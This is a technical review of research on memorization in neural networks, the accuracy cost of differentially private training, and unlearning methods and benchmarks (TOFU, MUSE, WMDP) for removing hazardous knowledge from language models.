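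A second experiment added ten handwritten characters from other alphabets, each with an arbitrary value from 0 to 9. Each character appeared in exactly one training example, and the test examples paired two of them. A network that added up three separate outputs had a test loss of 0.18 when it fitted the training data almost perfectly. When Zhou and colleagues discouraged memorization with strong *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, this network's test loss rose to 2.87, although its training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.0245. The network that mixed its inputs had a test loss of about 23 with or without strong weight decay, so memorization helped only the network that could combine what it had stored.

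The test used the same ten character images as the training data, so it measured whether the network had stored a value for each image, not whether it could recognize the same character in someone else's handwriting. Weight decay also acts on every weight, so the experiment shows how performance suffers when memorization is suppressed everywhere. A network that had lost only one of the ten characters should still handle pairs made from the other nine.

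### Removing narrowly used weights from a language model

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) edits one that is already trained. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues wrote the paper at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their method looks for weights that the model uses for only a few pieces of training text.

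It relies on the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training is designed to reduce. *Curvature* describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift in a particular direction, meaning a particular combination of small changes. For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small shift is enough to make the model recite the passage incorrectly.

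Averaging over many texts reverses this pattern. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and zero for 9,999 other texts, so its average is 0.01. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for all 10,000 texts, for an average of 1. Sorting by average curvature therefore ranks directions used for many texts above those used for only a few.

To estimate these averages, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. For each weight matrix *W* they recorded the signals *a* entering it and the gradients *g*, which measure how the loss responds to changes in its output. They then computed two average matrices, $\mathbf{A}=\mathbf{E}[aa^\top]$ and $\mathbf{G}=\mathbf{E}[gg^\top]$. If $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of **A**, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those of **G**, the weight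 matrix splits exactly into

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\left(u_i^\top W v_j\right)u_i v_j^\top,$$

and the curvature for component (*i*, *j*) is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Each component responds to one pattern of input, $v_j$, and produces one pattern of output, $u_i$. Its curvature is high when that input pattern is common and strong and the loss is sensitive to that output.

The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together make up 60% of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two weight matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. Among passages that the original model could continue word for word for 48 tokens, the share recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which they had not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%.

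The effect on other tasks depended on how much they needed stored detail.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | One test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Closed-book recall | 74–86% | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0% to 64.8% |
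| Mathematics | 66–74% | School word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9% to 3.4% |

The edited model could still use a fact that someone gave it, but it was worse at recalling the fact on its own. This suggests that reasoning depends mostly on widely shared weights and that a developer could remove stored facts without making the model reason worse. It also means that the edited model could still help someone who already has a dangerous document to use it.

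The edit damaged arithmetic more than factual recall, and the reason is unclear. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues consider whether the model memorized particular sums or calculates with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. If the second explanation is right, weights with low average curvature support specialized skills as well as memorized data, and deleting them will damage both.

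Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on those about rare relations. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy in naming a country's largest city barely changed. The ranking by rarity is only approximate because it comes from measurements on an earlier OLMo model with different training data. Companies also change chief executives, so the training text may have contained conflicting answers, which could also have contributed to the drop.

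These losses came from removing memorized material in bulk. The method had no forget set and deleted every low-curvature component in the chosen matrices, whatever fact or skill depended on it, so it damaged general trivia and arithmetic along with the recitation of memorized passages. A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of one pathogen would try to delete only the components that hold facts about it. The experiment does not measure how many components that would be, or how many harmless facts share them. If each rare fact has its own components, the losses could be close to the tiny ones in the theory, but they could be much larger if thousands of facts share each component.

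A comparison in the same study gives some support to the idea that targeting reduces side effects. Balanced Subnet, an earlier method, switches off individual weights chosen to increase the loss on a forget set while keeping it low on other text. It reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, while accuracy on TriviaQA without the page fell only from 78.0% to 76.6%. But it left 60% of the historical quotations intact, often produced nonsense when prompted with a memorized passage, and did far worse than the curvature edit on the set of factual relations.

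Neither result shows that the facts were removed from the model. Merullo and colleagues do not claim complete removal and expect that further training could bring memorized text back. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its *perplexity* (roughly the number of equally likely options it chooses among at each step) from 19.0 to 22.8.

The same edit improved an image model. Merullo and colleagues had trained the model with random labels on 10% of its images, so it could fit those labels only by memorizing them. The edit cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The image model lost nothing by forgetting these labels because they were noise, whereas much of what the language model had memorized was true.

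Other broad limits on memorization can suppress rare facts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a way to reduce copying by keeping a large model's output close to that of a much smaller one. When the method held a 70-billion-parameter model close to a 1.8-billion-parameter one, the large model wrote less accurate biographies. As the limit loosened, accuracy recovered quickly for frequently mentioned people. It recovered more slowly for rarely mentioned people and leveled off lower, because the large model was unreliable about them.

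### How much a language model can store

If a model's storage were scarce, each dangerous fact would take space from a harmless one, and removing it might even help the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from storing them. A string of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, contains 704 bits of information. If someone could use a trained model's predictions to compress the string to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604.

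As Morris and colleagues added strings, the total stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These tests used models with up to about 7 million parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter for a small set of weights added to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 in another family of small networks. The figure therefore depends on the network and on how long it trains.

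Even at the highest of these figures, a model's capacity is tiny compared with its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it must lose almost all the detail in that data. In their experiments on real text, models memorized individual samples until they ran out of capacity, then relied more on patterns shared between samples.

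A single fact takes up very little of a model's capacity. A birthday needs about 8.5 bits, not counting the bits needed to link it to a name, so a thousand birthdays need less than a millionth of the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity. Removing a thousand dangerous facts of similar size would free almost no capacity for other uses. Such facts are also so small that a developer can't rely on limited capacity to keep a model from memorizing them.

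### How recall depends on frequency

How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each training step adjusts the weights to fit the current text, so the average update toward learning a fact is proportional to how often that fact appears. A rare fact gets a few scattered updates, which later steps on common material can overwrite.

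Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the result by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted best:

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}T-5.19\right).$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *T* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives a score of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Making a model ten times larger raises the predicted score as much as choosing a topic with more than a thousand times as many works.

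Model size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency explained another 18%. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter version.

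These are correlations, and Smith and colleagues had to use published works as a stand-in for training data they could not see. Smith co-founded the service that graded the references, although the other four researchers checked its grades against human judgments. The formula describes whole topics and can't predict whether a model will recall any single fact.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar dependence on size using 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li also tested whether newer models score higher than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge per parameter had grown as fast as reasoning ability, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable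 from zero. Better training has let developers fit more reasoning into a given number of weights, but apparently not more arbitrary facts. This agrees with the curvature results, in which facts and reasoning depended on different parts of the model.

Scores like these can understate what a model has stored, because they measure only what it answers. Li counted refusals as failures, and the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8 as refusals became more frequent. Li attributes much of the fall to caution and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds on their knowledge.

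Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate storage from recall with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the answer and checked whether it could supply it. To test recall, they asked about the fact in several ways without the article. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones.

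When models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall, and at most 20% of those they had failed to complete in context. Since each question needed only one fact, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helped models find what they had already stored. An unlearning test that asks for short, direct answers could therefore count many rare facts as removed when the model still stores them but has trouble recalling them.

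Small models stored far fewer of the facts. Google's Gemma 3 failed the storage test on 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and on 23% at 27 billion. Even the facts on the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are not the rarest, because other websites may repeat them. A fact that appeared in only one obscure document would probably be missing more often, even from the largest models.

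## The accuracy cost of training with privacy guarantees

Training with differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any single training example. To learn an arbitrary fact that appears only once, a model must depend on the example that contains it. Privately trained models therefore show how much accuracy falls when developers suppress memorization throughout the training data. The loss is large, which might suggest that removing dangerous facts would also greatly reduce accuracy.

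### How private training works

Let *S* and *S′* be two training sets that differ in one example. A training procedure *A* is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set *O* of possible trained models

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta.$$

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any outcome can change between two training sets that differ by one example. The limit applies in both directions, so one example can neither raise nor lower that probability by much. A smaller ε makes the limit stricter. Developers usually set δ, a small allowance for exceptions, below one divided by the number of training examples.

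The definition of approximate unlearning uses the same inequality as differential privacy to compare an edited model with a retrained one. A privately trained model therefore meets that definition for any single example without any editing. The guarantee applies to the weights themselves, so it still holds if someone inspects them or trains the model further on other data.

The usual method is *differentially private stochastic gradient descent*, or DP-SGD. In each step, ordinary training takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which gives the direction and strength of the change in weights that would reduce the model's error on that example fastest. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. DP-SGD first clips each gradient *g* to a maximum length *C*:

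$$\mathrm{clip}(g)=\frac{g}{\max(1,\lVert g\rVert/C)}.$$

If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 12 is divided by 12, which leaves its direction unchanged. DP-SGD then adds enough random noise to the average gradient to obscure whether any one example was in the batch. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee slightly, and an accounting program computes the total ε for the whole training run.

The noise has to hide only one example, whatever the batch size, so averaging over a larger batch leaves less noise. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the remaining amount the noise-batch ratio and use it to predict how well a private model will learn.

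### The limit on memorization

Let *p* be the chance that a model gets a training example right after training on it, and *q* the chance without it. The memorization score is *p* − *q*. If δ is zero, privacy requires $p\le e^{\varepsilon}q$, which means that *q* is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}p$. It follows that

$$p-q\;\le\;(1-e^{-\varepsilon})\,p\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The score is at most about 0.10 when ε is 0.1 and about 0.63 when ε is 1. Applying the inequality to wrong answers as well lowers these limits to 0.05 and 0.46.

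The limit is much stricter for facts that are hard to guess, because *q* is then tiny. A model that never trained on the obituary has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the birthday. At ε = 2, training on it can raise that chance to at most $e^2/365$, or 2%. For a yes-or-no fact, where guessing already succeeds half the time, the same ε allows up to 93%.

Feldman uses this relationship to calculate the minimum accuracy lost to differential privacy. With ten equally likely labels, an ε of about 1.8 reduces accuracy as much as capping every memorization score at 0.5. Differential privacy also limits the total information a model holds about its training data. Brown and colleagues point out that the singletons an accurate model must store in their tasks are also the examples most likely to be sensitive.

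### What privacy costs a language model

Training with privacy guarantees more than doubled the error rates of early image classifiers on two tasks cited by Feldman. In these 2017 results, private models correctly labeled 98% of handwritten digits and 82.7% of photographed house numbers, while the same models trained without privacy scored 99.2% and 92.8%. Feldman expected better methods to close some of the gap, but argued that the long tail makes part of it unavoidable.

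Google's VaultGemma is the best-known private language model. When it was released in September 2025, its one billion parameters made it the largest open-weight model trained from the start with differential privacy. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Google engineer Sinha (2026) still presented it as proof that the method works at production scale. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states that the model's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences.

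The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of about the same size and an older model from OpenAI.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

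The largest gap is on TriviaQA, where VaultGemma's score was only 28% of the ordinary model's. The other three tests are multiple choice, so a model can get a quarter to a third of the answers right by guessing. Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), puts private training roughly five years behind ordinary training.

In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable verbatim recitation. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with recited some passages.

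*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested factual accuracy in longer answers. Models wrote Wikipedia articles from titles alone, and another language model checked their claims against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%. Neither comparison holds both data and size fixed, so privacy may not explain the whole gap.

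Comparing models of the same size also understates the accuracy lost to private training. McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters under many levels of noise and fitted curves to the results. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, while the best ordinary model would have about 10 billion. Since factual recall depends heavily on size, a private model trained with the same amount of computation would recall fewer facts both because of the noise and because it is smaller.

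More computing power eventually stops improving a private model. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the predicted loss stopped falling at around $10^{20}$ operations and 114 million parameters. Reducing it further would have required more people's data or a weaker guarantee. These predictions come from models that fill in missing words, but a modified version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1%.

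Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to appear before a privately trained model learns it. They trained a small GPT-2 model for 15 passes on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them, even after 900 exposures. The exact thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma, whose huge batches dilute the noise. But the experiment shows that private training can prevent a model from learning even facts that are repeated often.

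### Which examples lose most

If privacy reduces accuracy because it suppresses memorization, accuracy should fall most on rare and unusual cases. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this by cutting the eights in a collection of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model recognized 97% of new eights and 99% of twos. A model trained with differential privacy, with an ε of about 6, recognized 98% of twos but only 77% of eights.

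Clipping and noise, the two parts of DP-SGD, both contributed to the drop in accuracy on eights. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for eights had a length of 12, while those for common digits were below 3. Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 therefore shrank the gradients for eights most. A batch of 256 contained only two or three eights, too few for their gradients to stand out against the noise. With clipping alone, the model still reached 93% accuracy on eights, so most of the drop came from combining clipping with noise.

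Later theory supports this explanation. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces unequal losses to clipping, imbalanced data and differences in how strongly each group's distinguishing features appear. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the general features of a class from details that help only with unusual examples. In its model, noise disrupts learning of those details more. The theory compares upper limits on error, and actual errors may differ, but experiments on two image collections gave the same result. Models trained with differential privacy at ε = 8 were much less accurate on unusual images than on typical ones, while models trained without it were about equally accurate on both.

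The pattern is less reliable for groups of people. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a case where accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on common classes and 68 on a rare one. But in two collections of census-type data, the minority did not always lose more. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of groups or classes in six datasets. Privacy lowered overall accuracy in all six but widened the accuracy gap in only four. Choosing training settings for the private model narrowed the gap in three datasets and removed the effect of privacy in one.

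A group such as women or older people can be small and still easy to predict, because its members share patterns with everyone else. Feldman's theory predicts large losses when a group contains many separate kinds with few examples of each. With 5,000 kinds, for instance, cutting the number of examples from 50,000 to 10,000 raises the accuracy loss under the 0.5 cap from 1.5 points to 3.5. A list of rare diseases or obscure chemical reactions fits that description better than most demographic groups.

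### Why a topic differs from an example

These losses are not a fair guide to how much accuracy a model would lose if dangerous knowledge were removed, because DP-SGD affects every example. It clips each example's gradient and adds noise, whether the example describes a nerve agent or a village church. A developer removing a dangerous topic wants the model to keep what it knows about the church. In Feldman's Zipf example, forgetting 100 chosen singletons reduces accuracy far less than ignoring all of them.

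The measured losses also include side effects of the training method. Noise makes every training step less precise, and VaultGemma scored much worse than the ordinary model at choosing plausible continuations, a task that shouldn't depend mainly on rare facts. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even if VaultGemma's training data had no long tail. Editing a model to remove one topic might also have side effects, but the privacy results don't show how large they would be.

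Differential privacy is also a poor way to remove a topic, because its guarantee weakens with every additional document that covers it. Suppose 50 documents describe a dangerous technique and ε is 0.1. Removing the first document from the training data can change the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105. Removing the second can change it by the same factor again. After all 50, the factors multiply to

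$$e^{50\times 0.1}=e^{5}\approx 148.$$

In general, the exponent for *k* documents is *k*ε. If a model trained on none of the 50 would answer a question about the technique correctly 0.5% of the time, the guarantee allows a model trained on all of them to answer correctly up to 74% of the time. If the first model would be correct 1% of the time, the limit is more than 99%. The guarantee therefore gives no useful protection against learning the technique, although it strongly protects the privacy of each document on its own.

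The protection from VaultGemma's ε of 2 weakens much faster. The chance of recalling a birthday stays below 2% if it appears in one training sequence, but could reach 15% with two sequences and near certainty with three. These sequences can come from the same document. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues explain that their data could include a document up to seven times, though most sources repeated documents fewer than three times, and that the guarantee treats each repeat separately. A fact from a single obscure report could therefore have much less protection than the ε of 2 suggests.

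Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appears in many. This is what a privacy guarantee should do, since a private model still has to learn common knowledge. Much of chemistry and biology also appears in many sequences, including the parts that would help someone make a weapon.

A model can fail to learn a topic even when the privacy guarantee is weak. In the experiment with fictional capitals, 60 repetitions at ε = 13 gave an exponent of 780, which is too large to guarantee anything, yet the model failed to learn the facts. Differential privacy sets an upper limit on what a model could have learned from some documents. When that limit is too high to be useful, a developer has to test the model to find out what it knows.

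A developer could restore the guarantee by lowering ε. Keeping the exponent at 1 for 50 documents would require an ε of 0.02 for each document, one hundredth of VaultGemma's, and a topic with thousands of documents would need an ε in the ten-thousandths. Alternatively, the developer could treat each topic as a single unit, just as some systems protect all of one person's messages together. But this would limit what the model could learn from every topic, including harmless ones. Training would also average over far fewer units, and McKenna and colleagues show that private training performs much worse when there are few units.

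Grouping documents by topic also requires the developer to identify which ones describe the dangerous technique. Once the developer has that list, it would be simpler to leave those documents out and train normally on the rest.

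## Unlearning methods and what they cost the model

Once a model has trained on dangerous documents, the developer has to turn to unlearning. Most methods fine-tune the model on an objective with two terms. The forget term rewards bad predictions on the forget set, and the retain term rewards good predictions on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget term, which also affects how much the model loses besides the dangerous knowledge.

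### Running training in reverse

For a language model, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. *Gradient ascent* adjusts the weights to raise that loss on the forget set. If an obituary gives a birthday of 4 March, each step makes "4 March" less likely as the answer. Nothing in this procedure protects other knowledge, so developers usually add a retain term. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, call the combination *gradient difference* and write it as

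$$L_{\text{diff}}(w)=-L(S_F,w)+L(S_R,w),$$

where *w* stands for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set and *L* for the average loss. Training minimizes the whole expression, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ordinary loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it until the model collapses. The push also gets stronger as the model forgets: if the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, gradient ascent pushes down that token's raw score with a strength of 1 − *p*. The strength is 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the birthday and 0.99 when it gives the right date only a 1% chance. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on facts the model has already lost, and those large changes to shared weights can damage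 other facts.

Pushing the probability of the birthday far below 1 in 365, the rate for guessing, serves no purpose. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* that gradient difference sometimes raised the loss on the forget set above that of the retrained reference model. Entesari and colleagues avoid this by flattening the model's predictions toward equal probabilities, which gives the forget term an end point. They also turn the retain term into a fixed limit. For example, if the developer allows the loss on retained text to rise by 5%, the algorithm forgets as much as it can within that limit.

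### Why negative preference optimization collapses less

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) adapts a method for training models on human preferences. That method uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, uses only rejected answers, which are the texts to forget. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, write its forget term as

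$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\log\sigma(-\beta r)\right],\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_w(y\mid x)$ is the current model's probability of answer *y* given prompt *x*, $\pi_0$ is the original model's, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The setting β controls how soon the push fades.

The resulting gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2σ(β*r*). At the start *r* is zero and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. Suppose β is 0.1 and the answer is 50 tokens long. Once each token has fallen to about 37% of its original probability, *r* is −50 and the multiplier is 0.013. By then NPO has almost stopped, while gradient ascent would continue at full strength.

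Fading also weakens the removal. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removed the target data more strongly than NPO. When NPO fades also depends on the answer's length, because *r* adds up over tokens. With the same drop per token, a 10-token answer would still receive 54% of the full push. Di Gennaro and colleagues instead test individual tokens, and stop when, for most tokens in the forget set, the original token no longer scores clearly higher than the model's leading alternatives.

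### Redirecting internal activations

Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the model's output. *Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, works on its *activations*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the network processes a text. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give the loss as

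$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbf{E}_{x\sim D_F}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbf{E}_{x\sim D_R}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert M(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2\Big].$$

*M*(*t*) is the activation at one chosen layer for token *t* in the model under edit, and $M_0(t)$ is the activation in the original model. $D_F$ and $D_R$ are the forget and retain sets. The vector **u** is a random unit vector chosen before unlearning begins. The coefficient *c* sets how far to push activations along **u**, and α weights the retain term.

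When the model processes a paper on engineering viruses, the first term pushes every token's activation toward the same meaningless point, *c***u**, so later layers lack the information they need for a sensible answer. On ordinary text, the second term keeps the activations where they were. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the first term has a minimum, reached when the activations equal *c***u**. But scrambling the activations can minimize the loss even if the facts are still in the weights.

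Li, Pan and colleagues changed weights in only three layers, which kept computation low enough to use the method on a model with 34 billion parameters. They used research papers as the forget set for biology and general text from Wikipedia as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology and computing text to retain, but the method worked better without it, apparently because training on text so similar to the forget set restored the knowledge being unlearned.

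### Editing single facts

Qiu and colleagues distinguish unlearning from *model editing*, in which the developer specifies a new answer to replace the old one. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses editing to unlearn by making the new answer a marker that ends the reply. The method edits a matrix *W* that turns a vector *k*, representing the subject of a question, into a vector *m* that helps produce the answer.

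Let the columns of $K_f$ be the subject vectors for the facts to forget, and let $M_n$ hold the neutral outputs that should replace their answers. $K_0$ and $M_0$ hold the inputs and outputs for a sample of 100,000 entries of general knowledge. The simplest version of the edit finds the matrix $\tilde W$ that minimizes

$$\lVert\tilde W K_f-M_n\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde W K_0-M_0\rVert^2,$$

and least squares gives the solution directly:

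$$\tilde W=(M_nK_f^\top+M_0K_0^\top)(K_fK_f^\top+K_0K_0^\top)^{-1}.$$

Lin and colleagues add a projection that removes the directions used for the old answers from the layer's output. The developer can calculate this projection without a training run. For 50 facts, it removes at most 50 of several thousand directions, but it does so for every input. Removing the fact that one person was born in Lyon may therefore also remove part of what the layer uses for other people born there.

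This approach suits facts like the obituary birthdays, which have a clear subject and a short answer. It is harder to apply to a field like virology, because someone would first have to break the field into such facts.

### What the benchmarks can measure

TOFU is one of the few benchmarks for which retraining a reference model takes little compute. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the models learned nothing about them in pretraining, so building the reference model only requires repeating the fine-tuning without the forgotten authors.

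To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues calculate a *truth ratio* for each question about a forgotten author: the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with each probability adjusted for length. A statistical test then checks whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference model follow different distributions. A *p*-value above 0.05 means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the models match, especially when the forget set has only 40 questions.

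None of the four methods in the original study reached a *p*-value of 0.05 when forgetting two authors, although the models kept most of their other abilities. With 10 or 20 authors, some models passed the test but became unusable, and some wrote gibberish. Liu and colleagues later raised the *p*-value for ten authors from 0.09 to 0.79 without losing general performance. They used another language model to predict how the reference model would answer each forgotten question, then penalized the unlearned model for going past that prediction.

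*MUSE* (2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has separate tests for verbatim recitation, knowledge of the content, and signs that a text was in the training data. It also measures performance on retained material and how well a method handles larger or repeated deletion requests. GPT-4 wrote the knowledge questions, which cannot be answered from general knowledge and have short answers taken from a passage. MUSE can detect when a model has stopped reciting a book but can still answer questions about its plot. It does not test the removal of a whole subject that thousands of documents cover.

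WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the main benchmark for that. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, its experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous material. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable stand-in.

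WMDP has no retrained reference model, because making one would mean repeating pretraining without the hazardous material. Researchers can only check whether a score falls toward 25%, the result of guessing. Li, Pan and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security but not chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

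### WMDP scores since 2024

The table gives the original results. All scores are percentages except those for MT-Bench, which rates conversations on a scale up to 10. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The Zephyr figures come from the model card for *Zephyr RMU*. The Yi figures come from an early version of RMU that used a direction calculated from prompts describing the model as a novice or an expert, instead of a random one.

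| Test | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr after RMU | Yi 34B | Yi after early RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computer security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 | 7.10 | 7.65 | 7.11 |

RMU was a large improvement on older methods such as SSD, which lowered Zephyr's biology score by only 10 points and its MMLU score by 17. If Zephyr either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options, its biology scores imply that it knew 52% of the answers before RMU and 8% afterwards.

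Later tests suggest that this success depended partly on the model. Atil and colleagues applied RMU to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and gave each a combined score. They rescaled each model's WMDP and MMLU scores after unlearning so that guessing counts as zero, then subtracted the WMDP score from 1 and multiplied the result by the MMLU score. A model that guesses on WMDP and scores 60% on MMLU would get 0.47, so models of this size would score far below 1 even with perfect unlearning.

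| Model | Before unlearning | RMU | Atil and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

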